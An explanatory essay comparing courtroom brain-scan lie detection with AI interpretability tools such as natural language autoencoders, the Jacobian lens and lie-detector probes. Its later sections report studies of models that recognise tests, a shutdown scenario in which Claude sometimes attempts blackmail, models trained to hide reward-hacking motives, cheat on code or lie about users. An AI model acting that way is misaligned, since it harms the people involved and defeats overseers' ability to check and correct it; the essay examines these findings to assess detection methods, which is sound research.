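Stranch was especially troubled by the third scan, which she called a "best two out of three re-test". Laken had defended it by describing a "huge false positive problem", in which the test wrongly flagged 60 to 70 percent of truthful people. Stranch observed that this argument could justify retesting anyone until they passed. The argument also undermines the product, because if the company dismisses unfavourable results as probable errors, its test can only help the client.

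Semrau's lawyer relied on a 1993 case in which the same court had admitted DNA evidence when the technique was new. Stranch replied that a DNA expert tells jurors something they could not know for themselves, whereas a lie-detection expert gives them a second opinion on whether to believe a witness. Under Rule 403, she also held that a single result for all of Semrau's answers was little help to a jury deciding dozens of separate charges, since he could have been truthful "overall" and still have committed the three frauds.

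In a footnote, Stranch called the prospect of fMRI lie detection in criminal trials "intriguing and, perhaps, a little scary". She allowed that better technology might one day make such evidence admissible under Rule 403. Greely, in *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau*, thought the decision right "at least based on what we know now". His centre at Stanford had given the prosecutor information before the hearing, so he was not a neutral observer.

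### The Gary Smith case

A month before the Semrau appeal ruling, a Maryland judge refused to admit scans by the other company, No Lie MRI. Gary Smith, a former Army Ranger, was about to stand trial a second time over the shooting of his roommate, Michael McQueen. Smith said McQueen had killed himself. *Debate on brain scans as lie detectors highlighted in Maryland murder trial* (Laris, 2012) describes the test. Technicians told Smith to lie about his military service, such as by denying he had been deployed in Iraq, and compared those scans with others taken while he answered questions such as "Did you shoot Mike McQueen?"

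Frank Haist, a psychiatry professor who analysed the scans for the company, reported that Smith's brain activity during the questions about McQueen differed from his activity when he was lying. But a false denial of killing a friend might also look different from an instructed lie about Iraq. Haist conceded that he could not say with certainty that Smith was telling the truth, and said, "The MRI is not a truth machine." But the company's founder, Joel Huizenga, said the scans of Smith showed "beyond a shadow of a doubt that he is innocent", according to Vice's *Lie Detector Brain Scans Could Be the Future of Murder Trials*.

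Both sides cited Giorgio Ganis's experiment on countermeasures, in which tiny or imagined finger and toe movements cut the test's accuracy from 100 percent to 33 percent. The defence could use the 100 percent figure to support the test, while the prosecution could use the drop to challenge it.

After three days of testimony, Judge Eric Johnson called the issues "absolutely fascinating" but excluded the scans under the Frye test, which Maryland used at the time. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience quotes his conclusion that the method "has not achieved general acceptance in the scientific community". When Smith later faced another trial, his lawyer asked for a new Frye hearing, but the court refused.

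The rules have not become easier to satisfy since then. Maryland's highest court adopted the Daubert standard in 2020. A 2023 amendment to federal Rule 702 states explicitly that whoever offers an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. Pham had already applied that burden to Semrau.

### Would an accurate lie detector be admissible?

The objection in the New York case, *Wilson v. Corestaff*, was different: jurors don't need an expert to decide whether to believe a witness. Cynette Wilson said that a temporary employment agency had stopped finding her work because she complained of sexual harassment. Only one witness, Ronald Armstrong, could testify that a manager had given that reason, and Wilson wanted Laken to tell the jury that an fMRI test showed Armstrong was being truthful. Miller refused to allow this testimony in May 2010, on the second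 day of the Semrau hearing, writing that whether to believe a witness is "a matter solely for the jury". After ruling that no further inquiry was necessary, he added that even a quick look at the literature showed that scientists did not accept the method.

By that reasoning, better accuracy would not have helped Wilson. Miller quoted a warning from an earlier New York ruling that jurors might treat an expert's opinion about a witness as decisive, or be distracted from the case by a dispute between experts. Stranch raised similar worries, but she also doubted the science, and her footnote suggests that a sufficiently reliable test might overcome those worries.

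Meixner accepts that the existing tests are too unreliable for court but disputes Miller's objection. Research suggests that people are poor at judging honesty from behaviour, so a reliable test could help jurors. He also argues that the objection should not apply to recognition tests, because an expert who testifies that a suspect recognises the murder weapon leaves the jury to decide why. In PBS's *Could brain scans determine guilt or innocence in court*, Langleben says that such tests should assist a judge and jury but never decide a case.

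Meixner has the better argument if jurors can give a test the weight it deserves. If they would treat a 90 percent accurate test as infallible, the court's caution makes sense even for a test that accurate. Researchers can study how jurors respond, but the principle that jurors alone should judge honesty is a choice about how trials ought to work.

An employer or insurance company has no jury to protect, so it could ignore that principle. It would still face most of the scientific problems in Semrau's case, starting with an unknown error rate for the people it wants to test.

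### Brain fingerprinting in Iowa and Oklahoma

The EEG recognition test had seemed to succeed in court years earlier. Terry Harrington was serving a life sentence in Iowa for the 1977 murder of a security guard, John Schweer. In 2000 he asked for a new trial, and part of his new evidence was a brain fingerprinting test by Lawrence Farwell. Farwell testified that Harrington's brain held no information about the murder but did hold information consistent with his alibi. In 2003 the Iowa Supreme Court threw out the conviction.

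The court ruled for Harrington because prosecutors had failed to hand over eight police reports, most of them about another suspect, according to the opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *Harrington v. State of Iowa*. Witnesses had seen a man with a dog and a shotgun near the scene in the days before the murder, and police had found dog prints by the body. Harrington's lawyer could have used this in his defence. The main witness against Harrington was also an admitted liar who later withdrew his story. Withholding the reports had denied Harrington a fair trial. That settled the appeal, so the court gave the brain test "no further consideration", neither approving nor rejecting it. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a guilty person might also have forgotten details after more than 20 years.

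Oklahoma's highest criminal court examined the same method more closely in 2005, when Jimmie Ray Slaughter, facing execution for two murders, offered a test by Farwell as proof of innocence. Gary Lumpkin wrote in *Opinion Denying Second Application for Post-Conviction Relief and Evidentiary Hearing* that the court had only Farwell's sworn statement to rely on. Farwell had promised a full report within weeks, but six months later it had not arrived. The court ruled that Slaughter had raised the claim too late and with too little evidence.

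Lumpkin also found it odd that, according to Farwell's test, Slaughter's brain lacked information about important features of the crime scene. Slaughter had heard an expert describe the scene to the jury at his own trial, so he should have recognised those features whether or not he was guilty. Farwell had not told the court which details he used, and they may not have come up at the trial. If they had, the test missed knowledge that Slaughter almost certainly had.

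### India's conviction and the Selvi ruling

An Indian court went further than any of these in June 2008, when a judge in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma, a business student, of poisoning her former fiancé with arsenic, partly on the basis of an EEG method called the Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature test. Sharma sat in silence, wearing electrodes, while investigators read out statements such as "I bought arsenic". The judge accepted the result as a sign that she had "experiential knowledge" of the crime, meaning that she remembered committing it and hadn't just heard about it. That is a much stronger claim than that she recognized the statements, and by then she had heard the accusations many times. A higher court later released her on bail while she appealed.

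In May 2010, the same month as the Semrau hearing, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* on brain-activity tests, polygraphs and narcoanalysis (questioning a person under the influence of a drug). The court held that giving any of these tests without consent violates the constitutional rights against self-incrimination and to personal liberty. Even when someone agrees to a test, the results are inadmissible because the person has no conscious control over the responses. Courts may still admit other evidence that investigators find with the help of a voluntary test.

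The judges in *Selvi* also doubted that the tests were reliable, but their main objection was that the tests made people testify against themselves. Better technology would strengthen that objection, because a scanner that could really read a suspect's memories would do this more effectively. The ruling still governs Indian courts. In June 2025, in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar*, the Supreme Court relied on it to overturn an order that had accepted a police plan to use narcoanalysis on the accused.

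## What do companies claim to read in a model, and what have they shown?

Cephos had to defend its accuracy figures before a judge, but companies that announce interpretability tools do not. Anyone who wants to know what such a tool can do has to compare the announcement with the company's published tests. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire promised customers access to a model's "internal thoughts". In 2026 Anthropic announced two tools for reading the thoughts of its Claude models and published a long technical paper about each.

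### Goodfire's promise

Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, when it was less than a year old. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire wrote that its platform, Ember, gives "direct, programmable access" to an AI model's "internal thoughts". Anthropic invested, and the announcement quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supporting this kind of research.

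The announcement contains no test of whether Ember's output matches anything a model thinks. The nearest thing to evidence is a statement by Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, an early partner, that Goodfire's tools had extracted "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Biologists can check whether these concepts match real features of a genome. If they do, the model's activations contain useful information about DNA, which is valuable to know but falls far short of showing that the tools can read thoughts.

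Goodfire announced another funding round in February 2026. Around the same time, it published work on two narrower uses of interpretability. One was reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and the other was identifying a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Ordinary tests can settle both claims. Researchers can count a model's false statements before and after the change, and check that it hasn't just stopped answering hard questions. A biomarker has to work in patients whose data weren't used to find it. But success would not support the 2025 promise, because either method could work without anyone knowing what the model was thinking, just as a brain scan can forecast sales without showing what viewers felt.

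### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic announced its natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA produces sentences, unlike a probe or a sparse autoencoder. For example, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's text for the next line break mentioned a rabbit, and Claude then ended the second line with "rabbit".

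Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method. It uses three copies of the same language model. One, the target, stays unchanged. Training turns the other two into a verbalizer, which converts activations into text, and a reconstructor, which converts text into activations. They work as follows:

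1. The target model reads a passage, and researchers copy the activation *h* at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives *h* in place of one token in its instructions and writes an explanation *z*, which can be several hundred tokens long.
3. The reconstructor receives only *z* and produces a new list of numbers, AR(*z*), as its estimate of *h*.
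4. Training adjusts both models to make the estimate more accurate.

The quantity that training minimises, called the loss, is the average squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write the kinds of explanation that lead to accurate reconstructions. To report the result, the team converts the loss into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

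FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their explanations leave out 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. The score doesn't measure whether the missing part is important.

The loss doesn't require explanations to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the team gave both models a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked it to describe what a language model reading each one "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of the snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the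 reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to Opus 4.5 "deliberately" suggest the kind of answer they want and introduce unknown biases. An NLA's text reads like a description of thinking partly because its first training examples were imagined descriptions of thinking. Later training ties the text to the activation. The team found little sign that the text contains a private code, since paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

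An explanation can help the reconstructor and still be false. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a particular Korean king whenever a passage is about his dynasty. The reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of the dynasty and rebuild the activation well, even though many of the passages never mention him.

### How often are the explanations false?

The team found mistakes of this kind, which researchers call confabulations. It had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in each explanation and compare them with the passage given to the target model. The paper reports that NLAs make false claims about the passage "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training even though the reconstruction score (FVE) rose.

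Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from an explanation tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge whether any single claim was true.

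These checks all concern the content of the passage. A claim that the model suspects a trick or plans to deceive someone can't be checked against a passage. An advertiser had the same problem with a report that viewers secretly felt uneasy. Anthropic's researchers say they read the explanations for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before trusting a finding.

In one case the team found very good evidence that was independent of the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA's text referred to the eventual language long before Claude used it, and hardly ever referred to other foreign languages. The team suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched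 the training data. This shows that NLAs can lead researchers to good hypotheses, though it doesn't establish that Claude believed its users were Russian.

### Changing the model by editing an explanation

The team edited the explanations to test whether they describe something the model uses. In the text for the carrot poem, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

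The edit may have changed Claude's plan, or it may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment makes the second explanation less plausible. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the NLA's text to say even numbers were penalised, and changed the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. Changing the activation in a random direction had less effect.

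The edit replaced "reward" with "penalty" and did not give Claude a number to say, so the result is fairly good evidence that the activation carried information about the reward and that Claude used it. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude.

### Does Claude recognise a test?

Developers often test a model in staged situations before they release it. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Models sometimes write that a situation may be a test. Anthropic wanted to find cases where a model represented that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, but did not write about it.

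For each conversation, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses and generated an NLA explanation for each. Another model judged whether each explanation referred to an evaluation. If even one did, the researchers counted the whole conversation as showing awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that this happened on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions such as deleting important files, but in under 1 percent of conversations from real users.

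The 26 percent figure depends heavily on the number of tokens. If every explanation had the same independent 0.6 percent chance of mentioning an evaluation, 26 percent of conversations would be flagged using 50 tokens and 45 percent using 100, with no change in Claude. Comparing 26 percent with 1 percent is more informative, because the same rule produced both figures.

The result also depends on what counts as awareness. The team classed one explanation as aware that read "Consistent with swebench task format". But a model could represent a benchmark's format without representing that someone is testing it now, just as a student may recognise that a textbook question came from an old exam without believing that they are sitting the exam. The judging model had instructions to exclude explanations that only described a task's format, and it agreed with two of the paper's authors on 97 percent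 of 186 explanations. This agreement doesn't show that the NLA's text is right about Claude, because it only concerns what the text means.

Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made three changes that ought to strengthen or weaken such a belief, and checked whether the NLA measure moved in the expected direction:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary conversations. The measure exceeded 5 percent on ten of the evaluations, including seven in which Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.
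- **Steering.** They recorded how Claude's activations changed when a prompt stated that it was undergoing testing. Adding this pattern to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts in eleven evaluations to resemble real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed level on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

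Reviewers of neuromarketing wanted comparisons like these and seldom got them. The comparisons make it likely that the measure tracks something connected with testing, but other explanations are possible. A tool that only recognised exam-like text would also score evaluations higher than real conversations and respond to more realistic wording. The steering experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts the same. However, it inserts a testing-related pattern into the activations that the NLA reads, so it shows that the NLA can detect the pattern but doesn't show how often Claude produces it unaided.

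The measure can also miss Claude's awareness that it is being tested. In a test that tempts Claude to blackmail someone, Claude expressed suspicion in writing more often than the NLA measure flagged it. Even explanations for tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. The paper concludes that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how strongly or how often Claude believes anything.

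### Searching for a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an investigator discover why a model misbehaves. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

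An AI agent then questioned this version of Haiku and examined its activations. The agent succeeded if it discovered that Haiku's odd habits came from what Haiku knew about reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the training data, and that agents with other tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

Two features of the experiment made the task easier than a real audit. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had already learned the content of the fictional study. If it wrote about "known reward model biases" after Haiku had added chocolate to a recipe, the phrase could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own training. The phrase would help an investigator either way, but it would be a reading of the activation only in the first case. The researchers also knew from earlier work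 which layer was likely to contain signs of the motive. When they trained an NLA on a later layer, its text mentioned some of Haiku's individual habits but not reward models.

Every model the agents investigated in this test had the hidden motive. The test therefore estimates sensitivity but not specificity, like the brain-scan experiments in which everyone had stolen either a ring or a watch. An auditor would also need to know how often an agent with an NLA reports a sinister motive in a model that has none.

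### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic announced a tool that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The tool does not need a second language model to write explanations.

Suppose a researcher changes one number in an activation very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the numbers in the last layer, both at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of how much each final number changes for a small change in each starting number. The team calculated Jacobians for 1,000 prompts and averaged them to get a single table for each layer ℓ:

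*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *t* is the position of the activation and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that are peculiar to one context and keeps the activation's general tendency to make the model say certain words. To read a new activation, the researchers calculate:

lens(*h*ℓ) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ *h*ℓ))

The table *J*ℓ converts the activation into the form used in the last layer, and "norm" rescales the result. *W* and softmax, the model's usual last step, then give every token a probability. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

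Unlike a verbalizer, a fixed calculation like this cannot produce a made-up story. But it always produces a ranking, which a person has to interpret. The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", an attempt to hijack a model with hidden instructions, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words are related, so if "fake" is high on the list, the reader has to work out what is supposed to be fake. The researchers also report that some lists made no sense to them.

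The strongest evidence that the lists reflect something the model uses comes from interventions. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears on the J-lens's list in the middle layers. Each word on the list has its own direction in the activation. The researchers measured how strongly the directions for "spider" and "ant" were present, exchanged the two strengths, and left the rest of the activation alone. In symbols, if the columns of *V* are the two directions and *V*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the strengths are *c* = *V*⁺*h*, and the new activation is

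*h*(new) = *h* + *V*(*c*(swapped) − *c*)

Claude then answered "6". In 50 similar questions with an unstated middle step, swapping that step produced the matching answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The team also found that swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out "8". If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", the swap could have changed the answer directly.

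Another experiment tested whether Claude uses the same direction to answer different kinds of question. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to the correct ones for China. The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent), and in 101 (53 percent) when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. An arbitrary change would rarely produce the expected answer, so even 40 percent is good evidence that these directions affect what Claude says. The failures mean that the tool often did not capture, or did not completely change, whatever Claude was using.

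The J-lens directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, and much of its processing doesn't depend on them. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude worked on a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French but still continued the text in fluent Spanish. They warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-lens in the same way, so a reassuring list of words doesn't show that a model is safe.

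### The blackmail test

In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the J-lens listed "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. It also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

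The researchers then removed the directions for words related to testing and artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The increase in blackmail is too large to be due to chance. Claude still refused in most of the altered runs, usually because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising a test. How the removal led to the 13 attempts is less clear. It may have removed Claude's recognition that the scene was staged, or it may have stopped Claude from writing words like "test", and their absence may have changed its later reasoning.

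In roughly 52 of the runs before the removal, Claude did not write that it suspected a test, and it did not attempt blackmail in any of them. If the 7 percent rate had applied to those runs, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been only about 2 percent. Not writing about a test therefore does not seem enough to explain the blackmail, provided those 52 runs were otherwise similar to the rest.

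The team also applied the J-lens to models trained to misbehave. In the version of Haiku with the hidden motive, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared on the list even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the motive, and NLA audits need this kind of comparison too.

A model trained to cheat on coding tasks gave a more ambiguous result. At the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests, the J-lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which the paper interprets as a sign of deceptive intent. But many of these words already appeared after the model trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The documents may have given the model a tendency to deceive, or only made deception a prominent topic. Later training strengthened the signal, which fits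 the paper's interpretation but does not rule out the other explanation.

### What the invited experts concluded

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the J-lens paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Two of the experts, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop global workspace theory, which the paper's title refers to. According to the theory, people become conscious of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that makes it available to many parts of the brain at once. Dehaene and Naccache were the most enthusiastic commentators, calling the finding "a landmark in consciousness research", but they also listed large differences between Claude and a brain.

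Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He and two junior researchers had built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and he reported that they had replicated the paper's core claims. The individual results were mixed:

| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
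|---|---|
| Naming a concept after a swap | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Questions with an unstated middle step | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The questions with a middle step, which were the same kind as the spider question, did not clearly show that Qwen used that step to reach its answer. Nanda suspected that his questions were too easy, and thought the two failures might have come from a mistake by his team or from Qwen being a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable, but until someone tests them, the best evidence for rhyme planning and step-by-step arithmetic in the J-lens comes from Anthropic's own models.

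Nanda expected the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. He predicted "many false positives", either because the method makes errors or because people misread the words, and wanted data on how often they occur. He worried that removing the testing-related words in the blackmail test might mainly change what Claude writes, though he still expected some real effect. He was not fully convinced that NLAs are a good way to detect evaluation awareness. He counted agreement between an NLA and the J-lens as only modest support for either, because both may rely on the same features of how a model represents words.

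Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two co-authors wrote the third commentary for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. They found strong evidence that Claude can report and reason with some of its representations more easily than others. They were less sure that these representations form a single workspace. The J-lens selects directions because they influence what a model says, so their wide effects are unsurprising and could come from many separate mechanisms. Butlin and colleagues did not object to the name "global workspace", but they wanted more evidence of shared machinery behind it. They remained highly uncertain whether Claude has any experiences, and Anthropic's paper takes no position on that question.

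### How the announcements differ from the papers

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the J-lens to the public, as an earlier post had announced NLAs. Both link to the full papers and acknowledge that the tools are imperfect, but their wording is stronger than the papers' in several places, and they leave out some of the less impressive numbers.

| Subject | Announcement | Paper |
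|---|---|---|
| What an NLA produces | "Claude's thoughts" in the form of text | "Explanations of LLM Activations" |
| SWE-bench Verified | "Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" | A measure "best read as a relative metric" |
| False claims by NLAs | They happen "sometimes" | They happen "at a substantial rate" |
| What the J-lens reads | "we can read some of these hidden thoughts directly" | It "only approximately and incompletely captures" the underlying structure |
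| Swapping one concept for another | France becomes China in all four answers | The expected answer in 76 of 192 trials |
| Blackmail after the removal | "some of the time" | 13 of 180 runs |

The most important difference is in the SWE-bench row. The announcement hedges slightly by saying that NLAs "indicate" awareness, but it presents 26 percent as the share of problems on which Claude is aware of a test. The paper explicitly advises against reading the measure as an absolute figure. Most of the other differences are omissions. A reader who sees only that Claude threatened blackmail "some of the time" could easily imagine half the runs instead of one in fourteen.

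The papers also use strong language. The NLA paper's opening summary refers to cases where "Claude believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. The paper later says that the model's true belief is unobservable, which is why it needed the three indirect tests. The J-lens paper calls the tool "a window into a model's thought processes", but later cautions that a model could carry out a sophisticated plan without the J-lens showing any sign of it. Careful experiments can support the cautious statements in each paper without supporting the bolder ones.

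Anthropic has been much more open than the neuromarketing vendors who refused to disclose their formulas. It released code for both tools and versions that work on open models, and it gave Nanda an advance draft, which let him look for failures before the paper came out. But only Anthropic and those it gives access can examine the activations behind its results about Claude, including the 26 percent figure and the blackmail runs. Goodfire's announcement about "internal thoughts" describes no experiment that others could repeat.

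## Can a tool tell whether a model is lying?

Some interpretability tools give a verdict instead of a description. A lie detector for a language model is usually a probe that scores each reply and flags those above a cut-off. Researchers can measure how often it is wrong, as they did with brain scans, if they have replies they know to be lies and others they know to be honest.

### How researchers build a lie detector

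The best-known design comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers pair simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive.
2. They run each combination through the model and copy the activations at the last five tokens from a single layer.
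3. Training finds a direction in the activations that separates the dishonest examples from the honest ones.
4. To score a new reply, the researchers measure how far the activation at each token points in that direction, then average over the reply.
5. They set the threshold so that the probe flags only 1 percent of ordinary replies to everyday requests.

The two sets of training examples differ mainly in their instructions. The probe might therefore learn to detect an instruction to deceive and miss lies the model tells without being instructed to, so it needs testing on lies unlike those in its training set.

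### Finding truth without labels

Earlier researchers looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks truth. A probe trained on labelled examples is limited to questions that people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant to work without labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

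The team wrote out each question twice, once with each answer, and recorded both activations. From each activation it subtracted the average for all the versions with the same answer, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the word "yes". Training then looked for a direction that gave each version a probability *p* of being true and minimised

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

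The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving every answer a probability of one half.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When the team filled the prompt of one model, UnifiedQA, with wrong answers to other questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80 percent. The activations seemed to contain correct answers that the model was not giving.

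Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, replied that both this method and ordinary truth probes fail to generalise in very basic ways. They trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals and cities, and the probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts. When they negated those facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. The probes were probably classifying many statements the same way with and without the "not". Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 percent.

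Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training statements, perhaps how familiar a combination of words was. Later work dealt better with this failure. Bürger and colleagues (2024), cited in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), used two dimensions instead of one and could separate true from false statements across topics, statement types and model families.

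### From 96 percent to 73 percent

Apollo's researchers reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney and his colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies. Correcting the threshold, without changing the probe, lowered the detection rate on a role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 percent.

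Cooney and colleagues then tested Apollo's probe and other detectors on 31 open models. They asked trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, and used 64 prompts to make it lie. All the detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

The team also built 13 "model organisms", models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. Some assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers had evidence that this was a lie, because the models' written reasoning mentioned the user's gender just before the denial. The models also often acted on the assumption in unrelated tasks, for example by choosing feminine endings in a French translation.

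The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. For both measures, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
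|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still ranked a trained lie above an honest reply three times in four, so it still picked up some signal. But a threshold chosen on everyday requests no longer separated the two. The probe also did no better than chance when the researchers instructed an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender, so its failure there seems to come from the kind of lie rather than the extra training. The "did you lie?" probe worked on the instructed version (0.85) and got worse only on the trained one.

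These results agree with an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues used it to test existing detectors and found that they performed close to chance in many settings. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Most training examples for these probes are lies that a researcher asked for, so they are open to Nancy Kanwisher's objection that saying something false when told to isn't really deception.

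Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on both instructed and spontaneous lies. They gave models sensitive information and then asked about it, for example whether a hotel chain was delivering the food it had promised to refugee shelters. Usually the prompt also told the model to deceive, but sometimes the model misled the user without being told to. The probe separated the instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly. At its normal threshold, however, it flagged only 9 percent of 271 spontaneous lies by a small Llama model and 2 percent of 122 by a larger one.

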